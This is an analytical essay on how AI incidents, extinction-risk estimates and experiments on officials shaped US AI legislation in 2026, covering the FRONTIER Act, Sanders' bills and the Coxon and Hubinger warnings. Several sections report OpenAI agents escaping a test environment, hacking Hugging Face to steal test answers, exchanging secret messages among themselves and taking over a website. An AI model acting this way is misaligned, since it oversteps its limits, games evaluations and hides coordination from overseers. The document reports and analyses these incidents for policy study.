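Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a federal AI law that overrode state ones. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually agreed, and wrote that Mythos had motivated her, according to Bullock. In an interview for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), she said Mythos had "demonstrated in an instant" that AI comes with enormous risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, she also wrote a newspaper article that supported her case with a count of the flaws Mythos could find, which was in the thousands, rather than an estimate of risk.

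Trahan's explanation deserves some caution. Unions, consumer groups and fellow Democrats objected to her agreeing to override state laws, and pointing to a sudden new danger was a better defence than pointing to months of bargaining. Public opinion also favoured a bill. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Trahan and Obernolte also published their 269-page draft only 58 days after the Mythos announcement, so they had probably agreed on some of it beforehand. Still, her account is the clearest statement by any legislator in this episode that a particular event changed their position.

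Much of the draft's wording came from older laws. Bullock found that the draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, likewise described the draft as raising leading state laws to national standards. Mythos helped the draft gain a Democratic sponsor, but it didn't determine how many deaths count as a catastrophe or how much computation makes a model a frontier model.

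### The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives these figures:

| Subject | Figure |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training, including later substantial changes |
| Large developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
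| Very large developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Catastrophe | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Auditor's deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the government | 72 hours |
| Length of an emergency order | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final and renewable |
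| Largest civil penalties | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Deadline for the main regulations | 180 days |

The June draft had used California's revenue test of $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would also cover a laboratory that has few customers but spends billions on training. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said that tying coverage to spending would spare smaller companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

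The bill's compute threshold would miss the same recent Claude models as California's. It should arguably be lowered as training methods improve, but according to the summary, the bill only lets the regulator raise it.

None of the figures is a probability, but the bill would create a decision that depends on one. Very large developers would have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The summary defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and B the benefits, the safeguards are adequate when

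p × L < B, or p < B/L

Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $10 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The model passes if the estimated probability of catastrophe is below 2 percent, so it would pass at an estimate of 0.5 percent and fail at 5 percent. A tenfold difference between forecasters could change the outcome here, which is rare. However, the summary gives no method for the calculation, and an auditor might compare risks and benefits without writing down a probability.

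The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to explain the order in writing, state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and justify it at a fast hearing if the developer asks for one. Anthropic had complained in June that it received no such explanation or process. Bullock's list of the main safety provisions in the June draft includes no such emergency power, so the Fable dispute probably shaped this section.

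The bill might not prevent a repeat. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who gave a different reason, such as diversion, could argue that export controls were still available.

Political opposition led to another change. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. After objections, the sponsors narrowed the block to state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan has since revised the bill again, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

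### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

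The breach partly answered the question that the British tests had left open, because Hugging Face was a real company with people defending its systems. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". But no one is known to have died, and the theft of test answers fell far short of the $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. Although the breach was good evidence that a company could lose control of its agents, it provided little basis for estimating the probability of extinction.

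Two days after OpenAI's confirmation, Representative Erin Houchin used the breach to argue for the FRONTIER Act. She said an advanced AI system had broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" that week, and that companies shouldn't keep such incidents private. But Hendrix lists her among supporters of the June draft, so the breach can't explain her original support. The breach had more influence on what Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another early supporter, wanted in the bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he sought to add rules on containing models because of the incident and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September.

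### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar used the breach to justify a much stronger measure, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that companies are losing control of their technology, citing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI systems hacked other companies.

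The announcement gives most space to the Hugging Face case. It describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanging tens of thousands of secret messages, and quotes some of the messages, such as "We should obey collective". It also claims that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, but published accounts differ on this. Hugging Face traced the agents' activity on the internet to more than four days before the attack, or about 5 July if the attack began on the 9th. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. Those dates give a delay of about 11 days. But the same article dates the escape to between 11 and 13 July, which would make the delay less than a week. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity.

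Sanders and Casar also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses, and warn that bioweapons developed with AI might kill tens of millions. They don't say how likely such an attack is, and they don't cite the AI Impacts survey or anyone's p(doom). Instead, they support a compulsory pause by quoting promises in the voluntary safety frameworks of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if safeguards fell behind. They accuse the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

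Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, since a company couldn't escape the ban by training more efficiently. But matching human performance is a low bar for superintelligence. On the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A regulator might have to decide immediately whether the ban covered products already on sale.

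The bill's sponsors gave the incidents as the reason for it. Axios describes Sanders's demand for a pause as renewed, so the incidents explain only part of his position, though the ban on superintelligence was new. An Anthropic researcher gave a 10 percent estimate of extinction later in September, too late to have prompted the bill. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Measurements and older drafts

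Measurements, as well as events, helped make Mythos persuasive to officials. Their reaction would probably have been much the same if Anthropic had reported hundreds of flaws instead of thousands, because there would still have been flaws in every major operating system. The size of the British test scores mattered more. If Mythos had scored 7 percent on expert tasks instead of 73, it would have looked like a poor hacker, and the institute would hardly have called it a step up from earlier models.

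These measurements could be repeated or checked in ways that an estimate such as a 10 percent chance of extinction cannot. The British institute could run the same tests on older models and show how quickly scores were rising. Software maintainers could examine and fix the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The executive order also relies on measurement, because a classified test score will determine which models it covers. The score could change a decision about a particular model, but only about whether it joins a voluntary scheme.

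Forecasts are harder to find in the response. Anthropic warned in April that it would "not be long" before other developers had similar capabilities. This gave officials a reason to hurry, but Anthropic gave no date or probability. Earlier forecasts may have influenced officials privately.

The text clearly draws on earlier laws. Legislators who want to act quickly after an event need a bill that is already written, and in 2026 they had California's. Copying from it saved time, but they also copied its outdated compute threshold. According to Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now cited the Hugging Face breach when he endorsed the FRONTIER Act, but said that federal standards would ideally have been in place a year earlier.

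The two events together did not lead Congress to pass a frontier AI law. On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The final decisions that followed Mythos all came from the executive branch, which could sign an order or impose export controls without a congressional vote.

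## The 10 percent extinction estimate and Congress, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned that day with a public warning. By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI, a much stronger reaction than earlier extinction estimates had drawn. Senator Bernie Sanders had already put a similar number into a bill in March.

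### Hinton's figure in the data centre bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. The bill begins with findings, which explain why Congress is acting but impose no duties. They include a list of ten predictions, warnings and plans from well-known people in technology and business (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The ninth is Geoffrey Hinton's statement that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity.

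Hinton's estimate is the only probability of disaster in the bill. Most of the other entries concern jobs, wealth or surveillance, such as a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade. The list also quotes Elon Musk and Dario Amodei but leaves out their estimates of the danger. It uses Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" instead. The drafters seem to have picked quotations for their force, and Hinton's happened to contain a number. His quotation gives no time period, so it is an incomplete risk estimate.

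The bill has two main measures. The first would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have equipment for very dense computing. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and data centres that create union jobs and don't raise electricity bills. The second measure would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

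The bill's provisions could all stay the same if Hinton had put the risk at 1 to 2 percent. The condition closest to his warning requires federal reviewers to make sure AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity", but the bill doesn't set an acceptable probability for such a threat. The Secretary of Energy would have to report every quarter on data centres' water use, noise and wages, among other things, but not on catastrophic risk.

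Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also argued for the bill in public without the figure. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) leaves it out. Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and the announcement noted that more than 100 local communities had already enacted data centre moratoriums. Hinton's estimate counts as a mention, the lowest level of influence.

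### The panel of 29 April

Sanders returned to the subject on 29 April at a public panel in the Capitol, which lasted about 75 minutes according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video link from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan.

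Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) reports that one of the researchers said people who cite the 10 to 20 percent estimate are "not exaggerating it". He added that a recent paper by his team suggested the risk could be "a lot higher than 20%" if development continues without regulation. The summary doesn't name him, but he was presumably Tegmark or Krueger, because it describes the second expert as joining from Beijing.

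Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026) describes the event as a panel that Sanders convened, and Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) calls it a discussion, so the defence of the estimate wasn't committee testimony. The AI-written summary, however, calls the event a hearing of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee and the speakers witnesses. The best record of the defence is the video.

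The researcher's answer was more useful to a legislator than Hinton's figure in one respect, because he said it applied if governments didn't regulate AI. To judge a law, senators would also need his estimate of the risk with regulation. A law that cut the risk from 25 percent to 5 would be worth passing despite almost any drawback, but if it cut the risk only to 24 percent, a senator might look for a better one.

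Some House members were already worried about extinction in April. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reproduces an account of a subcommittee discussion on 16 April that "took a turn toward the existential" as members described their fears.

### Congress before the resignation

Four days before Coxon resigned, Congress was doing very little about AI. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that Sanders and two House Democrats had each called for hearings on the Hugging Face breach, and that 20 representatives had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule them. No committee appeared to be preparing a hearing. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign for the November midterms.

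Members also had plenty of evidence that AI agents could escape control. That same day, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was describing how closely the breach resembled a takeover, not estimating the probability of one.

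The summer's incidents weren't enough by themselves to get a hearing by early September, but they had led to new bills. On 23 July, for example, House members unveiled one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his post he said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake.

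Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate of more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. Marks said extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" and that senior employees were generally the most worried.

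Hubinger's number covers ten years, but Coxon was writing about the end of this decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030. "More than 10 percent" is also only a lower limit, so someone who believed the risk was 60 percent could have written the same sentence.

The posts spread quickly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon's had more than 115 million views by the following day, and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 150 million. Axios reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger supported it.

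### Nine days in Washington

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on 9 September. By the next day, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had written that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had called the risk "scary as hell". He said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

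President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-written tweets expressing fear of data centres and change. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving the last of its classified work off the company's models, which gave him another reason to discount the warnings.

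On 11 September, Solender reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, but their proposals differed widely. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their systems, while his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

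Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a bill on data centres. In a television interview on 13 September, he said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump wrote on his social network that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy.

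The senior committee Democrat was talking about Coxon when telling Solender that people with "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon hadn't given a number, so the member was objecting to the prediction of extinction, not to a particular probability. The member said "I think he's wrong" but still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from learning about AI.

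On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. The next day, Sanders was due to host a private briefing for senators with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Hinton may well have repeated his estimate there. But the summer's AI bills hadn't reached the House floor by 17 September.

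### The bills of November and December

Many Democrats had said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won the midterms. They won, and will take control of Congress in January. Three substantial bills on frontier AI were ready by early December. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
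| Republican support | None | Maloy | None formally |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Companies need approval to release a model | Models must meet federal safety standards | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would go further than the others. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

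None of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The election probably helps explain the difference, since Democrats who expect to control Congress have less reason to offer Republicans that concession. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes.

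Congress had not passed any of the three by early December. California did enact a law on independent auditors of AI around the time of Coxon's post, as The Korea Daily reported on 10 September. But the legislature's deadline for passing bills was 31 August, so neither Coxon nor Hubinger could have influenced the law's text.

The Trump administration had also tightened its oversight, even though Trump dismissed the risk of extinction. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and that the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Officials could want audits because of hacking, the danger that had led to Trump's executive order in June, without thinking that extinction was likely.

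### The reasons legislators gave

Hubinger's estimate could have prompted the calls to action that followed it, but it came too late to have prompted most of the bills that members promoted that week. The kill-switch bill, the FRONTIER Act and the ban on superintelligence were all public before he posted. The Cruz bill was probably under way too. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported early on 10 September, less than two days after his post, that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week. Senators could hardly have written and negotiated such a bill in that time.

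Legislators who explained their positions at length mostly cited events. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a letter that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) contains no probability estimates. In that announcement, Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

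Schiff's account is especially helpful because he later introduced the MONITOR Act. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* on 13 September that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". He mentioned the week's warnings, the loss of control over AI agents and the speed of progress, but gave no probability. He also called putting independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. His bill now includes independent testing, so its design draws more on a proposal he had already heard than on an estimate.

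Members of Congress may have found the estimate persuasive without repeating it. Reuters printed it near the top of its story about their reaction, so it must have reached many of them. A cautious politician might also prefer citing an undisputed hacking incident to citing a stranger's estimate of extinction risk.

Even so, an estimate one-tenth as high would probably have made little difference. People who wouldn't board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing wouldn't board one with a one-in-a-hundred chance either. If Hubinger had written "more than 1 percent", the reaction might have been somewhat smaller, but a member who wanted a select committee or a kill switch would have had no reason to ask for something else.

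### Insiders, incidents and the campaign

The two researchers' circumstances probably mattered more than the exact figure. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. That was a good answer to critics who say AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Some people suspected him of marketing, but admitting that the company had no plan to control its main product seems unlikely to help sell shares.

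Legislators also took the industry's fears as a reason to regulate. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Schiff was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". These remarks are about what companies want, so both men could have made them without any estimate of the risk.

A weakness in this argument became clear in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hubinger's estimate was personal, so Anthropic didn't contradict itself by proposing a weaker bill. But members who had treated his post as the company's position would have expected it to want a stronger one.

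The summer's incidents made the warnings easier to believe. A 2023 warning about losing control of AI had no such examples to support it. Irwin's account shows that the incidents alone did not produce the September reaction, but they may have been necessary for it.

The election and the public mood also pushed members to respond. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive. Polls showed public opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them quickly, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Two governors who had welcomed data centres, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict them.

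House leaders' plans for their last week before the election fit this explanation. They made time for a bill about data centres, which voters were already angry about, but not for one about extinction. The campaign also gave Democrats a reason to criticise Republicans for doing nothing and to promise action later, as Representative Joe Morelle did in one interview.

### Earlier warnings and similar numbers

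Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given estimates at least as high as Hubinger's lower limit, and all three were much better known. Several people had also left AI companies over safety. Lichtenberg compares the reactions:

| Warning | Probability reported | Response reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | 10 to 20 percent | Major news, no comparable political reaction |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | None | 6.1 million views |
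| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | None | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Employees of AI companies sign an open letter, July 2026 | None | More than 1,100 signatures |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, with Hubinger's support, September 2026 | More than 10 percent, from Hubinger | More than 100 million views within days |

The comparison shows that a high estimate isn't enough to cause a reaction like September's, even if it comes from a famous scientist who has just left his job or from inside Anthropic. Amodei, who runs the company, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance things would go "really, really badly", although that could include outcomes other than extinction.

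The available evidence can't show that the estimate was irrelevant, because no other case matches September's in everything but the number. Leike and Sharma gave no probability, but they also resigned before the summer's incidents, and Leike resigned before most people had an opinion about data centres. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply came out on the same evening, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate. Hourly view counts could show how fast Coxon's post was spreading before Hubinger replied, but they couldn't isolate the number's effect, because Hubinger's reply included both the number and a senior colleague's endorsement.

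The closest comparison is the July letter, which came out after the Hugging Face breach. Its signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Far fewer people noticed the letter than Coxon's post, but it had a clearer effect on legislation. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track how well AI systems can develop their successors, as a direct response to the letter. The sponsors published that bill before Coxon resigned. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities also resemble the letter's request more closely than anything in Hubinger's post.

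View counts are a poor measure of political influence. The counts in the table cover different lengths of time, and one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views don't make Hubinger's estimate more reliable than Hinton's.

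Some of the dozens of members of Congress who called for action within three days may have done so because their colleagues had, and a post on X doesn't commit anyone to a vote. The three bills are better evidence of lasting interest, since their sponsors were still working on them three months later. By then, however, the sponsors mainly cited the incidents and the warnings in general, and only one Republican had signed on to any of the bills.

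## Experiments on how officials respond to numbers and stories

The public record can't show how much of Congress's reaction in September 2026 came from the 10 percent estimate and how much from the other news. Experiments can separate such influences by randomly dividing officials into groups, giving each group different information and comparing what the groups do next. If the groups are large enough, chance differences between them mostly even out.

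Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave officials different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The most similar experiments compare stories with expert information, words with numbers, and large effects with small ones.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all of the more than 7,300 US state legislators. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI that December, but each office received one of six versions at random. Each version focused on either economic and geopolitical competition or the social and ethical effects of AI, and included a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

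The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the background-only emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent.

Those are relative increases. If 10 percent of the background-only offices had engaged, the figures would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance would often produce a gap of that size, so the result gives no good reason to think that stories work better than expert information. It suggests that both work better than an introduction to the sender. It is still surprising that stories work in a technical field, where governments have spent heavily on fellowships and task forces to supply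 expertise.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures, some of which have many full-time staff, engaged much more than those in states where legislators meet for only about a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI also engaged more. Offices engaged equally with the ethical and economic themes, regardless of the legislator's party.

A click doesn't show how a legislator would vote, and it may have come from an aide. On the four levels of influence, it ranks below even a mention, because nobody had to repeat anything in public. The expert information was neutral material about AI policy and didn't include a probability of catastrophe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a story about the Hugging Face breach would move a legislator more than a 10 percent estimate of extinction would.

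Another limit is that the experiment dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few legislators had taken a public position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examine what triggered partisan division. Legislators' responses to an email about the ethics of AI might differ more by party today.

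A message that gets attention may not win support. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, describes research at Penn State on how scientists can reach policymakers about subjects such as substance use. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories in messages about childcare policy could reduce state legislators' support. The Schiffs measured only attention, so their experiment could not have detected a loss of support.

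### Words and numbers

National security agencies often tell analysts to describe likelihood in words. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said it "does not condone" percentages for this purpose. One worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, and that a leader who trusts it will take risks too readily.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numerical probabilities changed how 407 officials in two military education programmes judged proposed actions. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel or lieutenant colonel, and the rest included foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department. The officials read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Half saw the chances in words and half in percentages.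 They then rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

Numbers did not make officials bolder. In the first group, 208 people at the National War College, average support across all scenarios was 0.10 points lower with numbers, which could easily be due to chance. The only clear drop, of 0.92 points, came in one version of a hostage rescue scenario with middling odds. The second group, 199 people at Air University, read only that version. Their support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points on average. The evidence that numbers make people more cautious is therefore solid for the public, but for officials it comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue scenario.

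Friedman and colleagues left open whether the caution reflects more careful thought about risk or a dislike of basing decisions on numerical judgements. Confusion is an unlikely cause, because officials who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their choices.

Arithmetic could explain part of it. The officers who read words learned that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and that, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. This sounds promising. With numbers, the same two judgements were 65 and 80 percent, and anyone can multiply them:

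0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

The rescue had barely better than even odds of succeeding, which is hard to tell from the verbal description. If officials worked this out, the numbers helped them think.

But the numbers may also have described a riskier mission than people imagined when they read the words. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into seven equal parts, one for each term, and used roughly the middle of each part as the term's number. The table compares these numbers with how people usually interpret such terms, according to a review by Mosteller and Youtz that Friedman and colleagues cite.

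| Judgement about the rescue | Words | Number | Usual reading of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Soldiers retrieve them alive, if they are there | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The enemy wounds or kills US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The mission wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

If the terms were read in the usual way, the chance of success would be 59 percent instead of 52, and the danger to civilians less than half as great. Officials who supported the mission less after seeing numbers might simply have been reacting to worse odds. The survey showed the seven terms in order, which should have corrected some of this misreading, but probably not all of it.

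Officials may also misread verbal estimates of AI risk. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice may call a catastrophe "unlikely", and an official may take that to mean a 16 percent chance. The official would be reassured to learn that the company meant 5 percent and alarmed to learn that it meant 35 percent. So replacing words with numbers could raise or lower concern, depending on what the official had assumed.

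It's also unclear which choice officials would see as riskier in AI policy. In the hostage scenario, caution meant holding back the soldiers. An official worried about AI might think releasing a powerful model is riskier, but one worried about the economy or China could think the same of a pause. If numbers make officials want more information before they act, the result could be more study and no law, much as the Senate working group asked committees to analyse AGI further in 2024.

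The same experiment nearly tests whether a different number would change a decision. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was 50, 65 or 80 percent, depending on the version, and other odds changed with it. Respondents generally opposed actions with poor odds and supported those with good ones. So people do use probabilities when judging a particular action. But these probabilities were all near the middle of the scale, where a change of 15 percentage points is easy to grasp. Published estimates of AI risk range from well below 1 percent to above 10 percent, and people may feel the difference between 0.4 and 4 percent much less strongly, even though it is tenfold.

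In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College group to estimate the chances that 35 statements about foreign policy were true, for instance that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages scored about 14 percent worse on average than those who chose from the seven terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half. Training might help, since Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of it significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. Officials who have practised giving probabilities may also be better able to question other people's.

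### Ten times the effect

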